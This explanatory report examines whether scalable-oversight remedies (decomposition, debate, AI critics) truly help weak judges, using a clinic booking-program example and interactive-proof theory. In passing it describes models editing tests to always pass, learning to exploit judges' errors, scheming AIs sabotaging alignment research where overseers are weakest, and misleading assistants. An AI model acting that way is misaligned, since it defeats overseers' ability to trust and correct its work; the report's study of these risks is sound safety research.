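# Do remedies for weak AI oversight reduce the difficulty or only move it?

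## The oversight problem and the three remedies

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task calls for. This report calls the supervisor the judge. The judge is a person or another AI model, usually a weaker and cheaper one, that decides whether to accept or reward an AI's output. A remedy is any procedure meant to make the judge's verdicts on such work more reliable. This report covers three remedies: decomposition, which splits a question into smaller ones; debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of the judge; and assistance, in which an AI helps the judge, most often by pointing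 out flaws.

Some tasks, such as playing Go, need no judge because a training program can use the rules to determine who won. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, contrast such tasks with economic policy, scientific research and the security of large computer networks, where no program can compute a score and a single person often cannot take in enough information to give one. Automatic checks can also fail where they exist. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes AI systems that, in slightly misconfigured software-engineering exercises, edit the tests so that the tests always pass and leave the actual problem unsolved.

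### Before use and during training

A judge's verdict matters once when somebody decides whether to use an output, and again when a developer trains the model that produced it.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a user's decision to accept or refuse an answer from a finished model. The model backs its answer with an argument that the user could not have produced. The harm from a wrong decision is limited to what that one output can cause.

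In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of output with high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a sample of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their scores. Its predictions serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the scoring instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for instance, an AI judge casts eight independent votes on each solution to a mathematics problem, and six votes in favour give a reward of 0.75.

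The same kind of AI judge can supply the reward in training and monitor the system once it is in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, explains that a cheaper model takes on both roles because human oversight costs too much to cover every action.

When human judges misjudge a model's output during training, the mistake also affects the model's later outputs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if judges cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. A model may even learn to exploit the judges' errors instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

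### A reviewer who could not have written the program

Suppose the manager of a clinic, who does not program, asks an AI for software to handle online appointments. The AI delivers 12,000 lines of code, a set of tests and a clear summary. The program has one serious fault, which is that it can give two patients the same slot. It checks that a slot is free before booking it, but if two patients press the button at almost the same moment, both checks can happen before either booking is written. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., 2026) describes users like this manager, who state what they want in ordinary language but lack the expertise, time or attention to check what the AI builds.

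The manager may be too slow to find this. At 200 lines an hour she would need sixty hours, and the AI could rewrite the program several times before she finished. Professional developers have the same trouble. In a software company, a developer submits changes as a "pull request", and colleagues read and comment on the changes before accepting or rejecting them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers there said that AI-assisted coding brings more and larger pull requests, which can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

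She may also lack the knowledge she needs, in which case extra hours do not help. If she does not know that a program can handle two requests at once, she can read the faulty lines all day and see only a sensible check followed by a sensible booking. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) holds that AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts about the world that people have not learned. A remedy that saves the judge time does not necessarily supply that missing knowledge.

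Or she may be too easily persuaded. The summary correctly states that all 300 tests pass, but none of them makes two bookings at once. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the general possibility that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a person interprets it. An overseer may therefore verify a correct statement and still come away with an impression that someone else chose for them.

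Her verdict can be wrong in two ways. False acceptance means approving a bad output, as when she installs the program with its fault. False rejection means refusing a good one, as when she rejects a sound program because of a harmless warning message. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) links these errors in code review to relying too much or too little on AI. Reviewers who rely on it too much approve plausible code without enough scrutiny, while those who rely on it too little reject useful code despite sufficient evidence.

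A judge can avoid either error by always giving the same verdict, so a fair score has to count both. Zhang and colleagues set a separate limit for each error. A review should accept a false claim with probability at most δ, and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. More checking does not improve both figures at once. Suppose the manager rejects the program as soon as one check fails, and she wrongly fails a sound part 5 times in 100. A sound program then passes ten independent checks with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 times in 100.

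The errors also do different harm in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false acceptance teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejection only withholds reward from good answers. That is a fair description of scattered mistakes, though a judge that regularly rejected correct but unfamiliar solutions would train the model to avoid them.

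### What the judge sees under each remedy

Decomposition breaks up a question that is too big for the judge, such as whether the booking program can ever give one slot to two patients. In Christiano and colleagues' iterated amplification, a person picks a useful subquestion and a copy of the AI answers it, and they repeat this until the person can combine the subanswers into an answer to the whole question. The AI then learns to reproduce the combined answers, which makes its copies better helpers on harder questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related use, in which people check the easier subtasks and a protocol passes their judgments up to the main task. The manager would see short questions, short answers and perhaps a few extracts of code, never all 12,000 lines. But somebody still has to choose the subquestions. The true answer to "Does the program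 check the slot before each booking?" is yes, and the fault is found only if someone asks what can happen between the check and the booking.

In the debate proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AIs see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the clinic, one AI says that the program never double-books. Its opponent replies that it does when two patients press the button together, and the first AI must answer that point. They continue until they reach a point the manager can settle herself, say by a trial with two simultaneous bookings. She sees only one line of argument out of the huge number that the AIs could have pursued. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice cannot rate a master's move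 but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether this holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Assistance leaves the output in one piece and gives the judge a helper. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to describe a flaw in an answer in plain language. The judge reads this critique along with the question and the answer before deciding. In the clinic example, the critique would point to the lines between the check and the booking and explain how two patients could both pass the check. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes nearly the same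 case, in which one model writes a whole code base, another reports possible bugs, and a person can confirm a reported bug much more easily than find it. Saunders and colleagues state that this approach assumes evaluating the help is simpler than evaluating the original work. The manager also has to remember that a reported bug may not be real and that a critic may miss others.

Debate and assistance can produce similar transcripts. In the training set-up of Kenton and colleagues, one AI writes a solution, another writes a critique, and the judge reads both, much as a judge would read a critique from an assistant. The set-up counts as debate because the two AIs' rewards are opposed. If the solver earns *r*, the critic earns 1 − *r*, so the critic gains whenever the judge turns against the solution.

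### Weak judges and known answers

Experimenters can score a judge only if they have ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the judge. Leike says a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and still have some ground truth. These requirements are difficult to meet together because real tasks that are hard to evaluate seldom have known correct answers.

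Researchers usually substitute a smaller gap in capability between a model and its overseers for the gap that superhuman AI would create. Bowman and colleagues developed one such approach, "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the outcome at the end. This puts the participants in roughly the position everybody would be in with a superhuman system, except that someone can catch their mistakes. In a simpler version, which Bowman and colleagues used, an answer key replaces the experts.

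Michael and colleagues created the gap by withholding a text from the judges, who chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and the debaters could reveal genuine quotations of up to 250 characters a turn. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, put language models in the human roles as well. In the comparisons that matter most for oversight, the judges were weaker than the debaters. In some tasks, the judge lacked an article that the debaters had. In others, including mathematics and logic, both sides saw the same material and the gap was in ability.

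A high score means little without a comparison, and the simplest comparison is direct answering, in which the judge works alone. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but nobody argues against it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, to represent a worst case of RLHF with an unreliable expert, and doubled its length limits so that the judge got as much text per round as in a debate. Making the consultant argue for wrong answers makes consultancy easier to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran "open" consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer, to measure how much a training signal from a weak judge would amplify mistakes that the AI already makes.

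When the experiment involves training, the correct answers have to stay out of the reward, because anyone who had them for the real task would train on them and would not need the judge. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues reward a stronger model based on the verdicts of a weaker judge that never changes, and use the correct answers only to measure the results. The one exception is a comparison run that rewards the model using the correct answers, to show roughly how well it could do with a perfect signal.

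For tasks without an answer key, Leike suggests planting a subtle flaw in a real output. Some evaluators get the original and others get the flawed copy, each working with or without a remedy, and the experimenters record who finds the flaw. This allows remedies to be tested on more realistic work, but a member of Leike's audience objected that an evaluator might spot traces of the editing instead of the flaw.

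All these designs share a limitation. A judge who has not read a short story is missing a few thousand words, which a debater can quote, but quotations cannot teach the clinic manager how to think about programs. Tasks with answer keys also tend to have sharply defined correct answers. Elasky and colleagues, who work with code and logic puzzles, treat the extension to vaguer tasks as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

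*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with two other oversight methods and observes that they shift the burden of evaluation in different ways. The clinic manager no longer has to read 12,000 lines, but depending on the method, she has to pick good subquestions, follow an argument between two AIs that know more than she does, or tell real bug reports from false ones. According to the conservation claim, remedies only ever move the difficulty, leaving the total unchanged. Can a remedy instead give the judge fewer wrong verdicts on the whole task with the same resources, after counting the difficulty that the remedy itself adds?

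## The claim that difficulty is conserved

Critics who say that remedies only move the difficulty make three different claims. The strict version is that total difficulty never falls, whatever procedure people use. The hidden-assumption version is that each remedy assumes something, such as a trustworthy assistant, that is as hard to secure as good oversight was in the first place. Critics who hold the expiry version accept that remedies help today but expect them to stop helping once AI is far enough ahead of its judges. One good experiment could refute the strict version without refuting the expiry version.

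### What counts as a genuine gain

Difficulty has no unit, so nobody can add it up directly, but people can count wrong verdicts and measure the time and computing used to reach them. A remedy brings a genuine gain if the judge gives fewer wrong verdicts on the whole task with the same time and computing. These totals have to include whatever the remedy adds, such as the hours the judge spends choosing subquestions or checking reported bugs, the debaters' computing time, and any delay. The verdict has to concern the whole task because a judge can receive a correct answer to every subquestion and still be wrong about the program.

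Let *q* be the share of outputs that are bad, and let δ and γ be the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The share of wrong verdicts is then

*w* = *q*δ + (1 − *q*)γ.

Suppose the clinic manager reviews many programs, spends six hours on each, and 20 in 100 are bad. Working alone, she accepts 60% of the bad programs and refuses 10% of the good ones, so her share of wrong verdicts is *w* = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. She then gets an AI critic and spends part of the same six hours checking its reports. She now accepts only 30% of the bad programs, but false bug reports lead her to refuse 15% of the good ones. *w* falls to 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18, or two fewer wrong verdicts in 100. If the false reports instead lead her to refuse 20% of the good programs, *w* rises to 0.22, and the critic makes her verdicts worse overall even though she catches 70% of the bad programs instead of 40%.

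The result also depends on how common bad outputs are. In an experiment where half of the programs are bad, the same critic, with the same 20% of refusals, would cut wrong verdicts from 35 to 25 in 100. A remedy that succeeds in a balanced experiment can therefore fail in a clinic where most programs are sound. People may also care more about one error than the other. If accepting a bad program does five times as much harm as refusing a good one, the manager should welcome the critic even at 20% of refusals. Only a remedy that lowers one error rate without raising the other helps for every mix of outputs and every weighting of the errors.

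### Whether checking is easier than producing

Each of the three remedies gives the judge something that is supposed to be easier to check than the original work. People usually justify this with the rule of thumb that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, solving a sudoku takes a while, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute or two. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check.

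The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this evidence comes from a biased sample. Problems in NP are easy to check by definition, so they cannot show that problems in general are easy to check. His counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts. If overseeing advanced AI is more like this problem than like sudoku, the judge gains nothing by checking the work instead of doing it.

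Wentworth's argument defeats the rule of thumb, but the strict version of the conservation claim needs a stronger premise, that checking with help is never easier than checking without it. The booking program is a counterexample. Once a critic reports the double-booking fault, the manager can confirm it within minutes instead of reading code for sixty hours. She would still save a lot of time if she had to investigate twenty false reports first.

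The critic helps the manager less when the program is sound. A single demonstration can prove that a program has a fault, but not that it has none. If the critic reports no faults, she has to decide how much to trust that report, which depends on how often the critic misses faults.

A judge can also avoid the halting problem by accepting only programs that come with an argument that they halt, in steps she can follow. She will then reject some programs that do halt because their makers could not supply the argument. This tradeoff is worthwhile if programs that halt are plentiful, but not if she needs a particular program. The theory of interactive proofs describes how much a weak checker can gain by making such demands of a powerful prover.

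It is also enough for the judge to know how good the offered answer is, which can take much less understanding than knowing the best answer. Someone who oversees a maze-solving AI can check whether it reached the exit and how long the route was without understanding any particular turn. These checks are enough only when nothing else about the route matters. If a delivery robot took the shortest route through a hospital ward, the overseer would need to check more than the route's length.

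The strict version of the claim covers every remedy and every task, so one fair comparison can refute it. Two groups of judges would need the same tasks and total budget, and the group with the remedy would have to give fewer wrong verdicts by more than chance could explain. A defender could reply that the budget left out the cost of building the helper. That cost should be counted, but a developer can spread it over every verdict the helper assists. A critic that cost $5 million to train and assisted with 50 million verdicts would add ten cents to the cost of each.

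### Oversight as a matter of quantity

Discussions of oversight often start from a single action by an extremely capable AI, with a harmful property too subtle for any person to understand. In the nearer future, a more common case is probably an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it, but too many for people to study them all that closely. Oversight then depends on how accurate the judges' labels are, how many labels the developer can get, what each one costs and how late it arrives. A label here is a verdict that the developer uses to train the AI or to decide whether an action may go ahead.

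Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 hours of review a month, and its AI takes 100,000 actions in that time. Each action gets six minutes of review, and reviewers will miss most faults that take longer than that to find. If a remedy cuts the time to find some of these faults from thirty minutes to six, reviewers will start to catch them. The developer benefits even if other faults would still take a week to find.

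Developers can also trade the number of labels against their quality. If larger models learn from fewer examples, the same 10,000 hours might be better spent on 2,000 labels of five hours each. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, an online post critical of the field, predicts that all the human labour available will be too little for robust alignment unless models learn from fewer examples. It rejects the common view that developers can solve the problem by paying more people or making do with a few thousand examples. If that is right, a remedy that gets more out of each hour of human labour relieves a real shortage.

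Delay is a separate problem. An AI agent that has to wait two days for permission to act is not much use, even if the decisions are always correct. During training, labels that arrive late describe an earlier version of the model, so they are less useful for correcting the current one. A long debate might therefore improve accuracy but still be a poor choice for urgent decisions.

Some remedies may be worth having even if they fail the same-cost test. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the debate method with Christiano and Amodei, said he thinks the training methods that produce aligned AI may be slower and more expensive than those that do not. He suggested that during a temporary pause in AI development, companies might be able to use methods that are two to ten times slower, which is difficult while they are racing each other.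 Such a method would fail the same-cost test but would still give companies a way to make AI safer, and competition would affect whether they used it.

Treating oversight as a quantity answers the strict version of the claim for a large class of ordinary work. But if an action is subtle enough, an AI project's entire budget would not be enough to judge it reliably, and oversight that is too expensive is then effectively impossible. The argument applies best to AI systems that are not far above human ability. In practice, a team has six minutes to examine an action by such a system, but it would probably recognize a dangerous one if it could spend the project's entire budget on examining it.

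### The assistant that has to be safe already

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* gives the clearest statement of the hidden-assumption version, which it describes as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A developer argues that a new AI is safe because a safe assistant helped people judge it, but nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant. The post compares the argument to a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the number one, and then that if it holds for any number it also holds for the next. Iterated amplification has the same structure because each model helps people train its successor, so the argument for its safety needs a first model that is known to be safe.

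The later links also have to be very reliable. Suppose each generation of models passes on its good behaviour with probability 0.98, independently of the others. After twenty generations, the chance that the behaviour has survived is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three.

Irving described the same difficulty to 80,000 Hours by imagining time running backwards. If developers already had a perfectly behaved superintelligence, they could have it supervise its own earlier training, and this would probably go well, perhaps even with current training methods. In reality, weaker early models have to guide stronger later ones, and Irving said that nobody knows whether that works.

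Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that alignment is extremely hard, made a related objection to Christiano's amplification proposal in 2018. People can check whether a helper's answer has a property they want, but it is much harder to check that the helper aimed only at that property. If many copies of the helper each add something small and unwanted to their answers, the person who combines the answers may never notice.

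Yudkowsky has also asked what happens when the human verdicts are poor. He imagines a foundation that holds an essay contest to learn what it has got wrong about the risks of AI, but whose panel always gives the prize to an essay saying that the risks are even smaller than the foundation thinks. He asks how anyone could train an AI on that panel's verdicts and end up with one whose views are better than the panel's. The same panel would presumably award a debate to the more reassuring side.

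One answer is to train the AI mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then have people judge how it reasons instead of whether they like its conclusions. They would check whether it changes its mind in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and is not faking, they might trust it to reach good conclusions on questions they could not settle themselves. This is easier for the judges, since people often recognise fair reasoning towards a conclusion they reject. But it assumes that good reasoning on tasks people can check will carry over to tasks they cannot, and finding out whether the AI is faking is much of the original problem.

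Supporters of debate have listed its assumptions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) argues that debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI a training signal that rewards what people actually want, if three conditions are met. Training must explore enough possible behaviour to find the good strategies, someone must solve the problem of obfuscated arguments (long, false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find), and the human input must be good. Listing these conditions makes the hidden-assumption version of the claim easier to test, because researchers can examine each one separately. Good human input about the small points at the end of a debate looks easier to get than good human verdicts on whole programs. The problem of obfuscated arguments looks much harder to solve, because it arises from the same lack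 of understanding that made oversight difficult.

The post that raised the objection offers one of several ways to weaken the demand for a safe assistant. It recommends that developers concentrate on AIs with simpler behaviour, which people can judge unaided. An AI that only points to lines of code and describes a possible fault might qualify, since the manager can test its reports. That AI would be the first assistant in the chain, although each step to a more capable assistant would still need its own justification.

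Another remedy is to rely less on the assistant's word. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate between AIs, describes a set-up in which a human judge must answer a question with two possible answers. If the judge finishes the debate understanding why one answer is right, she does not need to trust either debater, but she must be able to tell whether she really understands or only feels that she does.

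The post also suggests using AI-assisted judgment as an extra filter. People would judge a system once unaided and once with AI help, and would use it only if they judged it safe both times. With the first set of figures for the clinic manager, this rule would let through at most 30% of the bad programs and refuse at most 25% of the good ones. If the critic dishonestly praised everything, she would accept 60% of the bad programs, no better than she does alone. A dishonest critic can also waste her time and make her refuse good programs, but it cannot get a bad program past her unaided refusal, as long as she records that verdict before she hears from the critic.

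Researchers could test the hidden-assumption version by giving one group of judges an honest assistant, a second group an assistant trained to mislead, and a third group no assistant, all with the same total budget. If the judges with the misleading assistant still did better than those with none, the remedy would not depend on a trustworthy assistant, at least against deception of that quality. If they did worse, the critics would be right about the hidden assumption, and the next question would be how hard it is to ensure that the assistant is trustworthy.

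### Moving a bottleneck to an easier place

A remedy that moves the difficulty can still be worthwhile. Suppose the manager spends five hours choosing subquestions about the booking program and three hours checking the answers, and her verdicts are as reliable as if she had read the code for sixty hours. The difficulty has moved from reading code to asking questions, but she has saved 52 hours. If only a programmer would think of the right questions, however, she is no better off, because choosing them requires the same knowledge she lacked for reading the code.

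The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this reasoning to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. People could try to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence using only human labour, or they could first build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, then use its labour for the rest. Carlsmith calls such an AI an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. Building the MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people who could never build the superintelligence alone might still be able to build the MVP and finish the job with its help.

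The plan only helps if people can tell good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith thinks how well they can do this depends on the kind of research. It is easiest when the result is a number that should go up, and people also have a good record of judging ordinary science and mathematics. Their record is much weaker for conceptual work, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, which they must judge mostly by thinking about it. Some alignment research is conceptual. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental research first, and use it to test and improve the methods people need to judge the conceptual research.

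In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues describe a protocol that uses people's judgments on easier subtasks to reach a verdict on the main task. This protocol would move the difficulty in a similar way. People would judge pieces they understand, but the verdict would also depend on whether those were the right pieces and whether the protocol combined them correctly. An error in either could spoil the result even if every individual judgment was sound.

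Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that poor evaluation also holds back commercially valuable work, which gives companies a reason to improve evaluation. But he notes that mistakes may matter less in other fields and that the improvements may come too late. He also considers scheming AIs, which secretly work against people to gain power. Such an AI could sabotage its alignment research or hold back its best ideas, and might do so only where people are least able to notice. Moving the difficulty to an easier place would then fail, because the AI would be choosing where the difficulty went.

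### Gains that run out

Carlsmith also gives a simple example of the expiry version. He finds it hard to see how scalable oversight could help average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, evaluate new research in string theory. A debate might narrow a long paper down to one disputed equation, but the worker would have no way to tell which side was right. More time would not help much unless she spent several years studying physics. If superhuman AI is as far ahead of human experts as string theorists are of these workers, remedies that help today may help the experts very little.

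Irving gave 80,000 Hours several reasons to distrust today's results. A Go program trained to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a decent amateur, noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weak opponents. A judge that never improves may have a similar effect on the AI it trains. He also said that current models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments with these models are therefore weak evidence about debates between superintelligent ones.

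Irving's third reason came from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. It had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models probably apply what they learn in one area to another better than Sparrow did, but Irving does not think developers should rely on this as much as they do.

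Overall, he judged that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale". Christiano's view appears to be similar. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he did not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. So two of the three people who proposed debate in 2018 do not claim that the known remedies will last.

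Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), he opened a debate with Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 by proposing that "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligent AI, is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions and any close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. He accepts that existing methods are unproven, so he and Yudkowsky can agree about those methods and still disagree about whether people could find better ones. Irving has co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, to look for better methods.

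If the gains will run out, one option is to stop before they do. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues against building AIs for tasks as ambitious as running a company, and for a broad agreement to limit AIs to work that people can judge. A reply to the post objects that the danger comes from how capable an AI is, whatever job people give it. Developers who keep building more capable models but train them only on simple tasks would still have dangerous models, with fewer aligned ones to help deal with them. The reply instead favors an end to building more capable models.

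A temporary gain can still matter if people use it in time. Irving hopes that a model that starts out close enough to good behaviour can help train a better-behaved successor, and so on, but he thinks the process could equally run the other way. Suppose judges and their AI helpers initially reach the wrong verdict in 1 case in 100. If each generation of models cuts that error rate by a fifth, it falls to about 1 in 1,000 after ten generations, but if each generation raises it by half, it reaches 58 in 100. The two cases would look much the same for the first generation or two, so success with today's models cannot show which one developers are in.

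No present experiment can refute the expiry version outright, because nobody has a superintelligent AI to test. A proof could refute it by showing that a remedy works however far ahead the AI is, provided the proof's assumptions held for real judges and models. Experiments could provide evidence against the expiry version if they widened the gap between judge and AI step by step and the benefit held steady. They would also have to be able to detect a failure. Irving has written that the oversight experiments that followed the first work on obfuscated arguments were too weak, in various ways, to detect the problem. A more convincing experiment would use tasks on which a remedy is known to fail, and show that a modified version keeps working on the same tasks as the gap grows.

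## What proofs show a weak judge can gain

Suppose a judge wants to know whether a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,200. Working alone, she needs 1,023 additions. If she has two AIs debate the question, she needs at most ten additions and has to look up only one number. One AI, the claimant, states that the total is 51,200, that the first 512 numbers add up to 25,000 and that the last 512 add up to 26,200. The judge adds the two subtotals, and the claimant loses at once if they don't make 51,200. Otherwise, the opponent picks the half whose subtotal it says is wrong. The claimant splits that half into two groups of 256 and states their subtotals, the judge adds them, the opponent picks again, and so on. After ten rounds, one number is left. The judge looks it up in the list, and the claimant wins if it stated that number correctly.

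Suppose the true total is 51,300. If the claimant's subtotals add up to 51,200, at least one of them is wrong, and an opponent that has added up the list picks a wrong one. The same thing happens in each later round, until the claimant is defending a false figure for a single number, which the judge can look up. If the total really is 51,200, the claimant only has to give the true subtotals. Whichever half the opponent picks, the claimant's figure for it is correct, and so is the last number. The truthful side therefore wins in both cases, however clever the other side is.

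Debate still helps the judge when the cost of running the AIs is included. Suppose she takes five seconds over each addition and gets one in a thousand wrong. Alone, she needs 85 minutes and makes at least one mistake in 64 of every 100 attempts. In the debate, she needs about a minute and makes a mistake in roughly one of every 100 attempts. The two AIs do some 2,000 additions in total, which cost practically nothing to run on a computer. She gets fewer wrong verdicts for less money, so the strict version of the conservation claim is false in this setting.

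She could also have used a spreadsheet, but only because she trusts it. In the debate she doesn't have to know which AI to trust, as long as one of them is truthful and can add. If the opponent instead picked halves at random, a claimant that hid its lie in one half at each split would get caught only once in 1,024 debates.

### Interactive proofs and PSPACE

The example comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. It is sound if every prover has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. A debate has two provers, who argue for opposite answers.

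Irving and colleagues asked which problems such a debate could solve if an algorithm *H* took the place of the human judge. *H* must run in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. By itself, *H* can answer the class of problems called P. If one AI may offer a solution *x* for *H* to check, the answer is yes whenever there is an *x* that *H* accepts, and this gives NP. If an opponent may reply with an objection *y*, the answer is yes whenever

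∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

or in words, whenever some *x* survives every objection. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer.

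PSPACE includes perfect play in Go when the number of turns is limited, as well as some enormous counting problems. Irving and colleagues use the halving method to count prime numbers. The best algorithm they cite would take around 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a million billion, to count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. With the halving method, a judge would need about a hundred rounds of simple arithmetic and one test of whether a number is prime.

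Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. If the two were equal, a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer all these questions alone. A proof that P differs from NP would rule this out, because PSPACE contains NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP on 23 November 2026. The original conjecture was still unproved five days later, when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) appeared. The example with 1,024 numbers does not depend on these conjectures, since nobody can be sure of a total without reading every number or getting help.

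Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE. The second AI in debate is still useful because Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. People can judge whether a contract is fair, but nobody can write down their method as a program. Computer scientists model this kind of judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. Unlike Shamir's theorem, the theorem about debate still holds when the computation includes questions to an oracle.

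Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Their theorem assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. The second assumption matters because a liar might quickly make a false argument that an honest opponent could refute only with an astronomical amount of work.

### Limiting the honest side's work

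In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require that the honest side can win with little more work than the task itself takes, and that the judge needs far less time than that. Under their simplest protocol, the claimant writes out its whole solution step by step, the opponent points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the list of numbers, the claimant would write down all 1,023 additions, and the judge would check one instead of ten.

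If the task takes *T* steps, the honest side needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps. The number of times the judge consults human judgement does not grow with *T*. The honest side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. For tasks that fit the protocol, this answers part of the expiry version of the conservation claim, because a liar gains nothing by getting further ahead of the judge.

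People do not always agree, so the paper also treats human judgement as a matter of probability. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The claimant collects the studies, drops those with clear flaws in their methods, and analyses the rest. When it drops a study, it states how likely a person is to agree that the study is clearly flawed, say 3/4. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at only that study, and the claimant wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

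Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task, so the guarantee depends on a number *K* that limits how far they can move the result. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. The truthful side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, which repeated debates can raise. The number of human ratings grows with *K*². It is constant for a given *K*, but it can be large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the printed protocol gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version would presumably use far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

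The honest side must also be able to write a solution in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same model, explains why this can be impractical. Human judgement and an AI's reasoning are both computations, so on the usual view in computer science, a version of the reasoning in human-checkable steps exists and is at most polynomially longer. That can still be impractically long. If the AI needs a million steps and the checkable version needs the square of that, the honest side has to write out a trillion steps. An AI may also have learned a shortcut from its training data that would take a comparable amount of data to justify. The honest side could try to expand only the disputed parts, but this runs into the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither AI knows which part is wrong.

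### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A long written solution need not burden a judge who has to read almost none of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses Debate Query Complexity to measure how much the judge must read. For a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits, this is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be certain of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

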